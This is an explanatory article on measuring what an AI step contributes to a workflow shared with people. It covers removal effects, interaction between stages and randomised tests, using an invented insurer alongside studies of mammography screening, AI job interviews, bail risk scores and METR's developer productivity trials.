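# Attributing Outcomes to an AI Step Inside a Human Workflow

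## What it means for an AI step to contribute to a joint outcome

Attributing an outcome means working out how much each of its causes contributed to it. Epidemiologists do this when they divide the cases of a disease among its causes. Many organisations now face the same problem because they give an AI system one stage of a process and leave the others to people. In a hospital, software analyses a mammogram that two radiologists also read. At an insurer, a clerk takes in a claim, a model assesses it, and a senior colleague signs it off. The hospital wants to know how much the AI contributed to finding or missing a cancer, and the insurer wants to know how much it contributed to paying the right or wrong amount.

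People usually ask what an AI step contributed because they have a decision to make. Managers have to decide whether to keep the AI system and, if so, what to improve, since a bad result may come from the AI, the people around it or the handover between them. They also have to work out what they owe the vendor, which has become harder now that some vendors charge per result (for instance, per resolved customer query) instead of per user. In TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*, the analyst Craig Durr describes a case that the industry has not worked out how to price. The AI verifies the customer and pulls up the order, and a person then finishes in two minutes a job that would otherwise have taken fifteen. The vendor earns nothing for that query, although its system did part of the work.

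A workflow is a sequence of stages that together produce one result, called the joint outcome. People do some of the stages, and an AI system does another, called the AI step. An insurance claim, for example, could have been handled by different versions of the workflow, and each version would have led to some result for that claim. Statisticians call these results the claim's potential outcomes. The claim goes through only one version, so nobody observes the outcomes of the others.

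Greenland (2005), in *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation*, defines an effect as a numerical contrast, such as a difference, between the outcomes that would follow two different actions in the same subject. One side of the contrast is therefore always hypothetical, and the effect is undefined until somebody names the alternative action. In Greenland's example, smoking a pack of cigarettes a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and can prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Likewise, "the effect of the AI" is undefined until somebody specifies what the AI is being compared with.

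An estimand is the exact quantity that a study sets out to estimate. *What Is Your Estimand?* argues that researchers should define this quantity without reference to any statistical model, and as carefully as they choose their method of estimation. For an AI step, the estimand is a difference in outcomes between the real workflow and a specified alternative, including whatever replaces the AI step. Two analysts who choose different alternatives can therefore report different numbers for the same AI and both be right.

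### An insurer with three stages

Suppose an insurer handles claims in three stages. An intake clerk (I) goes through the form with the customer and corrects it. An AI assessor (A) reads the file and proposes a settlement. A senior reviewer (R) approves or changes the proposal. This example is invented but close to trade advice. In *Claims AI’s safest first win*, Green (2026) recommends evidence gathering as the first job to give an AI in claims, with people still making the decision.

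Each stage has a fallback for when it is absent. Without the clerk, the form goes forward as the customer filled it in. Without the assessor, the file goes forward with no assessment. Without the reviewer, the system settles the claim automatically using whatever information it has. Since each of the three stages can be present or absent, the workflow has eight versions. The joint outcome is the number of claims out of 100 that the insurer settles correctly.

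| Stages working | Claims settled correctly per 100 |
|---|---|
| None (all fallbacks) | 40 |
| I | 50 |
| A | 60 |
| R | 65 |
| I and A | 80 |
| I and R | 80 |
| A and R | 75 |
| I, A and R | 90 |

A real insurer would run the version in the bottom row and see the 90. It would have to estimate the other seven numbers, and most of the difficulty of attribution lies in those estimates. But even if it knew every number in the table, the AI's contribution would have no single value.

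### Three values for the same AI

A stage's marginal contribution is the difference in the joint outcome between a workflow with the stage and the same workflow without it. When all the other stages are present, this difference is the stage's removal effect. Removing the AI from the insurer's full workflow reduces correct claims from 90 to 80, so its removal effect is 10. Adding the AI when no other stage is working raises correct claims from 40 to 60, a contribution of 20. Adding it after intake, in the order the work happens, raises them from 50 to 80, a contribution of 30.

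Someone could reasonably argue for each of the three figures. A finance director considering cancelling the contract will point to the 10, since that is what the insurer would lose. An engineer comparing the AI with rival products on raw forms will quote the 20. The vendor will prefer the 30, and can fairly say that it describes what happens to the file between the clerk's desk and the reviewer's.

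Epidemiologists ran into this dependence on order long ago. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) considers how many stroke cases would disappear if smoking were removed, then high blood pressure, then diabetes and so on. The share attributed to each factor depends on which factors have already been removed, but the shares always add up to the effect of removing all of them together. The insurer's numbers behave the same way. In working order, the clerk adds 10 claims, the AI 30 and the reviewer 10, which together make up the 50 claims that separate the full workflow from the fallbacks. If the reviewer is counted before the AI, the clerk still adds 10, but the reviewer adds 30 and the AI 10, although neither the software nor the reviewer has changed.

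Breast cancer screening supplies a real case with almost the same structure. Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, followed 15,356 women in the German screening programme. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the software's result, and the software scored the same images independently. If any of the three raised a suspicion, the case went to a consensus conference. This process found 115 cancers. Because the readers worked separately, Lehnen and colleagues could go back through the recorded readings and work out what other combinations would have found:

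| Who reads the mammogram | Cancers found, of 115 |
|---|---|
| Two radiologists and the AI | 115 |
| One radiologist and the AI | 111 |
| Two radiologists | 105 |
| The AI alone | 102 |
| One radiologist (average) | 88 |

Adding the AI to a pair of radiologists finds 10 more cancers, and adding it to a single radiologist finds 23 more. Replacing the second radiologist with the AI finds 6 more than the usual pair, a difference small enough to be chance. A press release could accurately report any of these figures. The total of 115 leaves out any cancer that all three readers missed, so the top row is 100% by construction. The other combinations are reconstructed from recorded readings, assuming that a radiologist would read the same way with one fewer colleague.

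### Why removal effects do not add up

Removing stages one at a time from the full workflow accounts for only part of the gain to be credited. The insurer would lose 15 claims per 100 without the clerk (90 − 75), 10 without the AI and 10 without the reviewer, a total of 35. The three stages together raise the result from 40 to 90, a gain of 50.

The missing 15 come from overlap between the AI and the reviewer. With the clerk in place, adding either one raises the insurer's correct claims from 50 to 80. Adding both raises them to 90, not the 110 that two independent gains of 30 would give. Assuming that neither one spoils a claim the other would have got right, the 40 additional correct claims include 10 that only the AI gets right, 10 that only the reviewer gets right and 20 that either would get right. Removal effects leave out those 20 because when either the AI or the reviewer is absent,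 the other still catches them. The clerk's removal effect offsets five of the 20, since the clerk adds 15 correct claims in the full workflow but only 10 working alone, and this leaves the shortfall of 15.

This is called interaction, the part of the outcome that depends on stages acting together. For a pair of stages, it is their joint gain minus the sum of their separate gains. Starting from 40, the clerk alone adds 10 and the AI alone adds 20, so with no interaction they would reach 70 together. They reach 80, so the interaction is +10 and the two stages complement each other, presumably because the AI does better on a file that the clerk has cleaned up. The AI and the reviewer would reach 85 with no interaction, but they reach 75 in the table, so their interaction is −10 and they overlap.

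*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for a single decision, comparing the value of the AI's information on its own with its marginal value on top of what the human already knows. The marginal value is larger exactly when the human's and the AI's information are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be anything from zero upwards. An AI that repeats what the human knows adds almost nothing, however accurate it is. In their hypothetical example of a very rare disease, neither the doctor's observations nor the AI's reading of the records makes the diagnosis probable enough to justify treatment, but both together do. Tested alone, the AI would appear useless. These values assume that the person uses the information optimally.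 People who count the same evidence twice, once in their own judgement and again in the AI's advice, can decide worse with the AI than without it, so the marginal contribution can also be negative.

When stages complement each other, their removal effects add up to more than the joint gain. In the example without the reviewer, the clerk and the AI together raise the insurer's result from 40 to 80, a gain of 40. Removing the AI lowers the result to 50, a loss of 30, and removing the clerk lowers it to 60, a loss of 20, so the removal effects sum to 50. The same problem arises in public health. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* starts from the observation that the shares of a disease attributable to several exposures can sum to more than 100% when each share is calculated separately.

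In the screening data, the software and the pair of radiologists mostly found the same cancers. The software missed 13 of the 115 cancers and the radiologists missed 10, which leaves 92 that both would have found. Removing the AI would lose 10 detections, and removing both radiologists would lose 13. Reading these removal effects as shares of the credit would leave four-fifths of the detected cancers credited to no one.

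### What fills the gap

In the insurer's table, "without the AI" means that the file reaches the reviewer with no assessment. The insurer could instead compare the AI with a human assessor or with the model it used the year before. Suppose the older model, with the same clerk and reviewer, would bring the insurer to 87. The new model then contributes 3 relative to the older one, while its removal effect against an empty stage is still 10. Greenland makes the same point with a heavy smoker who dies of lung cancer at 54. How many years he would have gained without the cancer depends on how one imagines removing it. If he had never smoked, he would also have avoided much of his risk of heart disease. If an unusually good chemotherapy had cured the tumour, a heart attack might still have killed him soon afterwards. Greenland recommends that policy analyses compare actions that somebody could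 actually take.

The choice of alternative explains much of the apparent disagreement over AI in mammography. Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, pooled 13 studies with about a million screening examinations and grouped them by the AI's role. Where the AI replaced one of two readers, the programmes found about as many cancers as before (a ratio of 0.98), and the effect on how many women they called back varied from study to study. Where the AI decided which examinations needed a human reading, or a second one, detection again held steady, but call-backs fell by 11% and initial readings by 44 to 70%. One of the trials in the review, from Sweden, tried several arrangements on the same women. Two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 examinations, one radiologist with the AI 4.70, both radiologists with the AI 4.84, and the AI alone 4.43.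 Compared with two radiologists, the AI raised detection when added to both, saved a radiologist's time without lowering detection when it replaced one, and left detection roughly unchanged when it worked alone.

Saved time also shows that the joint outcome needs to be defined as carefully as the alternative. In the study by Lehnen and colleagues, the AI third reader found 10 more cancers, but the consensus conference had to review 2,264 cases instead of 1,403. The AI therefore contributed to cancer detection but made the conference's workload worse.

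*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a useful template for reporting an AI's effect. A claim must specify the people and the task, the kind of AI access, the size of the change, the outcome, the comparison condition and the period. For the insurer, it might read: "On household claims received in the spring, adding the AI assessor raised correct settlements by 10 per 100, compared with the same clerks and reviewers working from unassessed files, over three months." The claim "Our AI settles 90% of claims correctly" does not fit the template because it credits the AI with the joint outcome and has no comparison condition.

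A claim about what an AI step contributes should state the period it covers, because people adjust to the AI and would then have to adjust to its absence. If the assessor is switched off for a week, the reviewers will struggle with files they are no longer used to reading without it. If it stays off for a year, they may relearn the skill, or the insurer may hire someone. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) describes a field experiment in which students with an ordinary GPT-4 interface did better than a control group while they had it and worse once it was gone. Taking the AI away from people who have worked with it measures the skill they have now, not the skill they would have had if they had never used it. Ferguson and colleagues give a similar warning about their word "removal", which in their calculations refers to a population that never had the risk factor.

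The removal effect can make an AI look better as the workflow gets worse. In an arithmetic example from Heydari that starts from the same figures as the insurer's, performance with the AI falls from 90 to 85 while people's performance without it falls from 80 to 70. The removal effect grows from 10 to 15, although the insurer would settle fewer claims correctly. If staff who had never had the AI would still manage 80, the AI's contribution compared with never adopting it is only 5. The insurer would be wrong to report the rise from 10 to 15 as progress, because it comes from reviewers getting worse at working without the AI.

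### Which comparison each decision needs

To decide whether to keep the AI step, the insurer needs the removal effect, measured against the best process it could switch to. That effect is 10 claims per 100 if the alternative is an empty stage, and would be 3 if the alternative were last year's model. Another way to change the workflow is to remove the people. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, argue that a combined workflow is worth keeping only if it beats both the humans alone and the AI alone. They reanalysed six clinical settings in which doctors judged chest X-rays or possible melanomas with and without AI support. In all six, doctors with the AI scored better on average than doctors without it, though in two settings the gain was too small to separate from noise. In all six they also scored worse than the AI alone. A hospital that compared only doctors with and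 without the AI would have concluded that the combination worked. These were reader studies, done outside a hospital's daily routine, and the AI alone does not always do best. On a coding benchmark that Khosravi and Huo cite, programmers working with an AI agent passed 31% of the tasks, against 19% for programmers alone and under 1% for the agent alone. The insurer's workflow also beats both alternatives, with 90 against 80 for the people alone and 60 for the AI alone.

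Deciding what to improve requires comparing the present workflow with the same workflow after one stage is made better. A removal effect is a poor guide because a stage can be indispensable and already as good as it will get. The clerk has the largest removal effect in the example, but that alone is no reason to spend money on intake. The insurer needs to know which claims still go wrong and which stage could have caught them. A better AI adds little if its extra correct assessments are on claims that the reviewer already corrects. The overlap of 20 claims suggests having the reviewer spend less time on the claims that the AI handles well. Lehnen and colleagues examined the cancers in their study in this way. All nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were of a relatively low-risk type, while the 13 cancers it missed included four that were triple-negative, an aggressive type. This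 breakdown is more useful than any total for deciding where a radiologist should focus.

How to calculate payment depends on its purpose. The most the insurer should pay the vendor is the value of the AI's removal effect against the best available alternative, because that is all the insurer would lose by ending the contract. If the insurer wants to share a bonus for all 50 extra claims between the vendor and its own staff, removal effects are not enough, since they leave 15 claims unassigned. Crediting the stages in working order assigns all 50, but the AI gets 30 and the reviewer 10 only because the AI comes first. The usual solution is to average each stage's marginal contribution over every possible order, which gives the Shapley value.

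## Randomised tests of a workflow with and without the AI step

To average over every order, the insurer needs all eight numbers in its table, but it has only the 90. The surest way to learn another is to run the corresponding version of the workflow on randomly chosen claims and count how many it settles correctly. Software companies call this an A/B test, and medical researchers call it a randomised controlled trial. Each group of cases that goes through one version is called an arm.

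### How the test finds the removal effect

Suppose the insurer wants to know what it would lose without the AI. The clerk takes in every claim as usual. When the clerk closes a file, a computer randomly sends it either to the AI assessor and then the reviewer, or straight to the reviewer. Weeks later, an auditor works out what the insurer should have paid on each claim, without knowing which arm the claim was in. If the insurer's table is right, about 90 claims in 100 will be correct in the arm with the AI and about 80 in 100 in the arm without it. The difference of 10 in 100 estimates the removal effect.

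The test can estimate the removal effect, which is an average over all claims, although it cannot show what the AI did for any single claim. Each arm is a random half of the claims and so a fair sample of the whole. One arm therefore estimates what would happen if every claim went to the AI, and the other estimates what would happen if none did.

An ordinary comparison between claims that went to the AI and claims that did not lacks this property, because somebody decided which claims went where. Suppose half of the insurer's claims are simple and half are complex, with these results per 100:

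| | With the AI | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Simple claims | 96 | 88 |
| Complex claims | 84 | 72 |
| All claims | 90 | 80 |

If staff send four in five complex claims to the AI but only one in five simple ones, 86.4% of the AI's claims come out correct, against 84.8% of the others. The AI appears to add less than 2 points because it got the harder work. A random draw gives both arms about the same number of complex claims, and the gap returns to 10 points. It also roughly balances the arms on things nobody at the insurer recorded, such as how flustered the customer was. With 500 claims in each arm, the share of complex claims will typically differ by two or three points between the arms, and the difference shrinks as the test grows.

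The random draw should come as late as possible, because a clerk who knew that a file would get no AI assessment might take more care over it. The test would then also measure the effect of more careful intake. The insurer has to judge correctness in the same way in both arms. Complaint counts would miss overpayments, because customers complain only when the insurer pays too little.

### Claims, reviewers or offices

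The insurer can randomise individual claims, reviewers or whole offices. If it randomises claims, every reviewer handles claims with and without the AI assessment, so differences between strict and lenient reviewers cancel out. The drawback is contamination, in which one arm affects the results of the other. A reviewer who reads AI assessments all morning may learn which documents to check and then check them in the afternoon on files without an assessment. If this raises the result without the AI from 80 to 83, the measured effect will be 7 instead of 10. Contamination can also inflate the effect. Reviewers who find the unassessed files tedious may leave them until they are tired, and if the result without the AI drops to 77, the measured effect will be 13.

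Randomising reviewers largely prevents this, because each reviewer works either with or without the AI step throughout. Reviewers who share a room still swap tips, so an insurer worried about this can randomise offices instead. But an insurer with thousands of claims and 50 reviewers may have only six offices, and then a single regional hailstorm can decide the result. A sensible rule is to randomise the smallest unit that contains the spillover.

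### How many claims the test needs

Small tests mislead. If the true rates are 90% and 80% and each arm has 20 claims, the arm without the AI will do at least as well as the other in about one test in four. Researchers usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of cases needed in each arm is then about

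n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two arms. The term in square brackets measures how much single claims vary. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

For 80% against 90%, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25 and the squared difference is 0.01, so the insurer needs 7.85 × 25, or about 200 claims per arm. For 88% against 90%, the bracket is 0.196 but the squared difference is only 0.0004, so the insurer needs about 3,800 claims per arm. Detecting a difference one-fifth the size therefore takes about nineteen times as many claims. An insurer can measure the value of having an AI at all within a few weeks, but may need a year to measure the value of a slightly better model.

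These figures are valid only if claims are independent, which they are not when the insurer randomises reviewers instead of claims. Fifty claims handled by one strict reviewer resemble one another, and they all fall in the same arm. The intraclass correlation r measures this resemblance as the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between reviewers. If each reviewer handles m claims, the insurer has to multiply its sample by 1 + (m − 1)r. With 50 claims each and r = 0.05, the multiplier is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45. The 200 claims become 690, or about 14 reviewers per arm, and the 3,800 become about 13,000, or more than 260 reviewers per arm.

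Giving each reviewer more claims adds little information. With r = 0.05, 50 claims from one reviewer provide as much information as 14.5 independent claims. Five hundred would provide as much as 19, and the figure would stay below 20 however many claims the reviewer handled. An insurer that randomises reviewers to prevent contamination therefore needs at least ten in each arm to detect a difference between 80% and 90%, however long the test runs. When each reviewer works in both arms, the differences between reviewers cancel and the multiplier does not apply.

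### People who ignore the AI, and people still learning to use it

Suppose the reviewers open the AI's assessment on only 80% of the claims in the AI arm. The standard approach is intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps every case in the arm that the draw assigned it to. The reviewers chose which assessments to skip, perhaps because those claims looked routine, so dropping the other 20% would bring back the imbalance that the draw removed. With every case kept, the difference of 10 between the arms measures what the insurer gains by putting the AI into the workflow, given how its reviewers actually treat it.

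A vendor may want to know the AI's effect when someone reads its assessment. If the AI has no effect on claims where nobody opens the assessment, and nobody in the other arm has access to it, then the gain of 10 per 100 claims comes from the 80 where a reviewer opened it. The effect on those is 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5 per 100. This figure applies only to the kind of claim where reviewers chose to look, so it does not predict what would happen if the insurer made them open every assessment. If reviewers ignored the AI so often that the difference fell to 5 per 100, the test would also need more claims, about 900 per arm instead of 200.

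People also change during a test. Reviewers may distrust the AI for the first month and later learn where it is reliable, or they may trust it at first and then notice a few bad mistakes. An effect of 4 in the first month, 10 in the second and 16 in the third averages 10, but an insurer planning next year's budget should expect an effect closer to 16. Reporting the effect by month reveals this trend, though randomising by claim hides part of it because reviewers apply what they learn from the AI to the claims without it. In a long test, people who always work with the AI may also lose the skill of working without it.

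### An AI interviewer and human recruiters

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2026) describes an experiment at a recruitment company that hires customer service staff in the Philippines. A computer assigned about 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. In all three groups, a human recruiter reviewed the interview and the applicant's scores on a standardised test, then decided whether to make an offer. The July 2026 version reports that applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to receive a job offer. More of them also started work and stayed, and the people hired were no less productive.

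The earlier, August 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports that 67,056 of 70,884 applications were eligible for random assignment. The company set unequal shares, with 40,103 applicants assigned to the AI, 13,557 to a human and 13,396 to the choice arm. Unequal arms are not a problem as long as the researchers compare rates.

| Per 100 applicants | AI interviewer | Human interviewer |
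|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 9.73 | 8.70 |
| Started the job | 6.62 | 5.63 |
| Still employed after a month | 5.42 | 4.62 |

The 12% increase amounts to one additional offer per 100 applicants. Detecting a difference that small takes about 12,400 people per arm by the formula above, not far below the 13,557 in the human arm. A company hiring 200 people a year would have too few applicants to run this test.

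The rates in the table cover everyone the computer assigned to an arm, whether or not the interview went well. About 5% of the AI interviews ended because the applicant was unwilling to talk to an AI, and another 7% had technical failures. A company using such an agent would face both problems, so they belong in the result. Jabarian and Henkel also compared only the applicants who had accepted an offer, and 73% of those in the AI arm started the job, against 69% in the human arm. This comparison is weaker because the interviewer influenced who received an offer, so the two groups may differ in ways that random assignment no longer controls. The productivity finding has the same weakness. According to a review of AI in hiring, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), only some of the hires had performance records, and each of the three measures covered a different set of workers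 and months.

In the arm where applicants could choose, 78% picked the AI, and they scored lower on the language and analytical tests than those who picked a human. Because these applicants were not randomly assigned, comparing the two groups would have meant comparing weaker applicants with stronger ones.

The experiment measures the effect of replacing a human interviewer with an AI one. Measuring what the interview itself contributes would require an arm with no interview. The replacement also changed how recruiters judged applicants. In the human arm, they judged people they had interviewed themselves, while in the AI arm they judged a recording and transcript, knowing that an AI had conducted the interview. They gave AI-interviewed applicants higher interview scores on average, but relied less on those scores and more on the language test when deciding on offers. Some of the additional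 offers could therefore reflect greater leniency towards people the recruiters had never spoken to. If recruiters had only been more lenient, however, a smaller share of the people they chose should have stayed in the job, but 56% of those offered a job in the AI arm were still employed after a month, compared with 53% in the human arm.

The experiment was also open to contamination between arms. Its registration, *Voice AI and Job Interviews* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), lists the individual applicant as the unit of randomisation, and the same recruiters judged applicants from every arm. Recruiters who had read many thorough AI interviews may have begun to ask more thorough questions themselves, which would make the measured effect too small.

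### A judge with and without a risk score

At the insurer, an auditor can work out the correct settlement whatever the reviewer decided. In many workflows, though, the decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. For example, a bank does not find out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid the loan. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025) call this the selective labels problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* and show how far a randomised test can overcome it.

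The experiment by Ben-Michael and colleagues took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. When the police arrest someone there, a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release the person on a signature or demand cash bail. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the person's age and criminal record to predict the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. A further rule turns the predictions into a recommendation. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of the cases. The analysis covers 1,891 first arrests and leaves out repeat arrests, because a judge who has already seen a person's score may remember it in a later case.

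The judge can mistakenly release someone who then commits a new crime, or demand cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble if released on a signature. The court finds out about the first mistake, but nobody can observe the second, so the test might seem able to measure only the first.

The random draw solves this problem for the comparison between the two arms. Because the draw makes the arms alike, the share of people who would stay out of trouble if released is the same in both, apart from chance. Each of these people is either released, and the court sees that nothing happened, or given unnecessary bail. Suppose that, per 100 cases, the judge releases 60 people who stay out of trouble when deciding alone, and 57 when the score is available. Since the share who would stay out of trouble is the same, the score led to three more unnecessary bails per 100, although nobody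 knows how many there were in either arm. In symbols, let a(1) and a(0) be the shares released without a new crime, with and without the score, and let b(1) and b(0) be the shares given unnecessary bail. Since a(1) + b(1) = a(0) + b(0), b(1) − b(0) = a(0) − a(1), and the court can observe both terms on the right.

The judge agreed with the score 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it, but Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the share of wrong decisions or in either kind of error. They describe these estimates as fairly precise, so a large benefit is unlikely. The judge still went against the recommendation in more than a quarter of cases.

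No arm of the experiment let the score decide alone, yet the design also allows a comparison with that arrangement. The formula can produce a recommendation for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it. Each case then falls into one of four groups:

| | Judge released the person | Judge demanded cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Score recommended release | Same decision | Different decision, outcome of release unknown |
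| Score recommended cash bail | Different decision, outcome of release known | Same decision |

Cases where the judge and the score agree don't affect which of them does better, because both are right or both are wrong. Where the score recommended bail and the judge released the person, the outcome shows which was right. The outcome is unknown only where the score recommended release and the judge imposed bail. Suppose these are 5 in 100 cases. If all five people would have stayed out of trouble, the judge made five mistakes that the score would have avoided, and if all five would have committed crimes, the score would have made five mistakes that the judge avoided. The difference in error rates therefore lies in a range 10 percentage points wide. When the two disagreed, the score was usually harsher, so most disagreements had known outcomes and the range was narrow enough to be useful. Having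 two arms narrows it further, because wherever the judge released more people in one arm than in the other, more outcomes are known in that arm.

The score alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge. Which one is better overall depends on how bad that mistake is compared with releasing someone who commits a new crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues found the judge clearly preferable if unnecessary bail is weighted at least 1.78 times as heavily as such a release. The score was not clearly preferable at any weight they tried, from 0.01 to 100. They also had Llama 3, a language model from 2024, make the same decisions from the same facts, and its decisions also imposed unnecessary bail more often than the judge's. Much stronger models now exist, so this result mainly illustrates that an experiment can evaluate an AI that did not exist when the experiment began. The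 data were interim and covered about 40% of the cases enrolled.

### Developers who would rather not work without AI

A randomised test needs a group that works without the AI, and people increasingly refuse to be in that group. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has had this problem with software developers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the group's first trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks they intended to do, such as fixing a reported bug, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Listing the tasks before the flip matters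 because people with an AI may split their work into more pieces or write longer code, which would raise counts of tasks or lines of code without raising productivity.

The developers expected AI to shorten their tasks by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20%. The recruiters at Jabarian and Henkel's company underestimated the AI instead, and nearly half of them expected its hires to stay in the job less often. A manager who asks staff how much an AI step contributes may therefore be told that it helps when it hurts, or the reverse.

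In the trial's raw averages, tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. By the developers' forecasts, however, random assignment had put slightly harder tasks in that arm, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the figure to 19%. Becker and colleagues could safely make this adjustment because the developers had made the forecasts before the tasks were assigned. The 19% measures the effect of allowing AI, as in an intention-to-treat analysis. Developers left the AI unused in 16.4% of the permitted tasks for which the researchers had labelled screen recordings, and used it despite the ban in 3 of 54 recordings. The researchers found no clear learning effect over the first 30 to 50 hours with the main tool.

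The models in that trial date from early 2025 and are long out of date. METR started a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, and Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust its results. The trial had more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Some developers had turned the study down because they did not want to do half of their work without AI, although it paid $50 an hour for tasks they chose themselves. METR (2026) reports that 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that an AI could finish in two hours but that would take them 20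 hours alone.

Despite these refusals, the comparison is still fair for the tasks that remain, since the coin still decided which of them got the AI, but it no longer covers all of the developers' work. If the missing tasks are those where AI saves the most time, the trial understates the effect on their work as a whole. Suppose that developers hold back tasks that take up a fifth of their working hours, and that AI would halve the time those tasks take. If the trial measures a saving of 4% on the remaining work, the total saving would be about 13%. METR believes that its figure is probably a lower bound for this reason, but notes that only a minority of developers and tasks were affected, which limits the bias. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have kept some people away.

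The argument depends on developers recognising which tasks AI speeds up most, and similar developers thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. But a developer can be wrong about the average and still know that an agent will finish a particular task overnight. We can therefore be fairly confident about the direction of the bias, but its size is guesswork. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an independent reanalysis, estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, or 20% with a deliberately high adjustment for the missing tasks.

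Unfinished work is a worse problem because it biases the comparison. Some developers were less likely to complete a task that had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one completed none of these tasks. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the tasks completed without AI were easier than those completed with it, and AI looks less useful than it is. The insurer could have the same problem even though it can order its reviewers to take part. A reviewer who dislikes the files with no assessment can put off the awkward ones until the test is over. The insurer should count a claim that is still open at the end against the arm it was in.

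METR considered assigning each developer to one arm for the whole study. Developers would then not hold back individual tasks, but even more people would refuse to join, and the test would need more participants to reach the same precision. METR also listed shorter experiments, better-paid experiments, and a fixed set of tasks that every participant has to do. Separately, it has explored whether 5,305 transcripts of its own staff's work with coding agents could replace an experiment.

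In November 2026 METR piloted set tasks in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Participants had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, and were randomly assigned Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, two Anthropic models. People with Fable 5, the newer model, needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody had to work without AI, which removed one reason to refuse to take part. But the result measures only the difference between two models, so an insurer that tested its assessor only against last year's model would still not know the removal effect. As people come to regard working without AI as unreasonable, this may be the only kind of test they will accept.

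### One change to one workflow

Even a perfect test does not divide the credit for the joint outcome. The insurer's 10 does not mean that the AI is responsible for 10 of the 90 correct claims and the staff for the other 80. Testing the clerk and the reviewer in the same way would not settle the shares, because the removal effects do not add up to the joint gain. To find out how the AI and the reviewer overlap, the insurer would have to run a factorial experiment, which tests the workflow with both, with each alone and with neither.

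The result also applies only to the workflow in which the insurer ran the test. The AI adds 10 when a reviewer checks its proposals and 30 when nobody does. If the insurer responds to a successful test by halving the time its reviewers spend on each file, the effect could fall inside or outside that range. The average doesn't show which claims changed either. The AI may have corrected 10 claims in every 100 and introduced no errors, or corrected 15 and introduced errors in five.

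A difference in averages also cannot distinguish people who reason better with an AI from people who copy its answers, as Riedl and Weidmann (2026) point out in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They analysed data from 667 people who answered questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with one of two language models. People improved by an estimated 24 percentage points with the stronger model and 16 with the weaker one. To explain these gains, Riedl and Weidmann needed to know how well each model did alone on each question. People improved even on questions the AI could not solve, so they were not just copying. In a second dataset, where people received the AI's advice but could not discuss it, people with the AI again did better on average, but did worse than people working alone on every question the AI got wrong.

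The insurer can collect the same information at little cost by having the AI assess every file in both arms and hiding its assessments from the reviewers in the arm without the AI step. The auditor's verdicts will then show how often the AI alone would have been right and which of the reviewers' mistakes it would have caught.

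## Estimating the AI's effect from records when nothing was randomised

Many organisations never run a randomised test. Some switched the AI on for everybody at once. Others have staff who refuse to work without it, which is one reason METR intends to study observational data as well as running experiments. These organisations still have records of which cases went to the AI and how they turned out. Comparing those cases with the rest takes minutes, but the comparison is unfair if one group had harder cases.

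### Easy claims for the AI, hard claims for people

Suppose the insurer lets an AI system settle some claims on its own while people settle the rest, and staff send the AI mostly easy claims. A quarter's records look like this:

| Settled correctly | Easy claims | Hard claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the AI | 736 of 800 (92%) | 110 of 200 (55%) | 846 of 1,000 (84.6%) |
| By people | 180 of 200 (90%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 660 of 1,000 (66.0%) |

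The AI beats people by 2 points on easy claims but does 5 points worse on hard ones. The insurer receives equal numbers of each, so the AI would get 73.5% right if it settled every claim, and people would get 75%. The AI is therefore 1.5 points worse on an equal mix, although it appears to be 18.6 points better.

Difficulty is a confounder here because it influences both whether a claim goes to the AI and whether it ends up correct. Sensible routing is enough to bias the estimate, though a vendor can also bias it deliberately by choosing easy cases.

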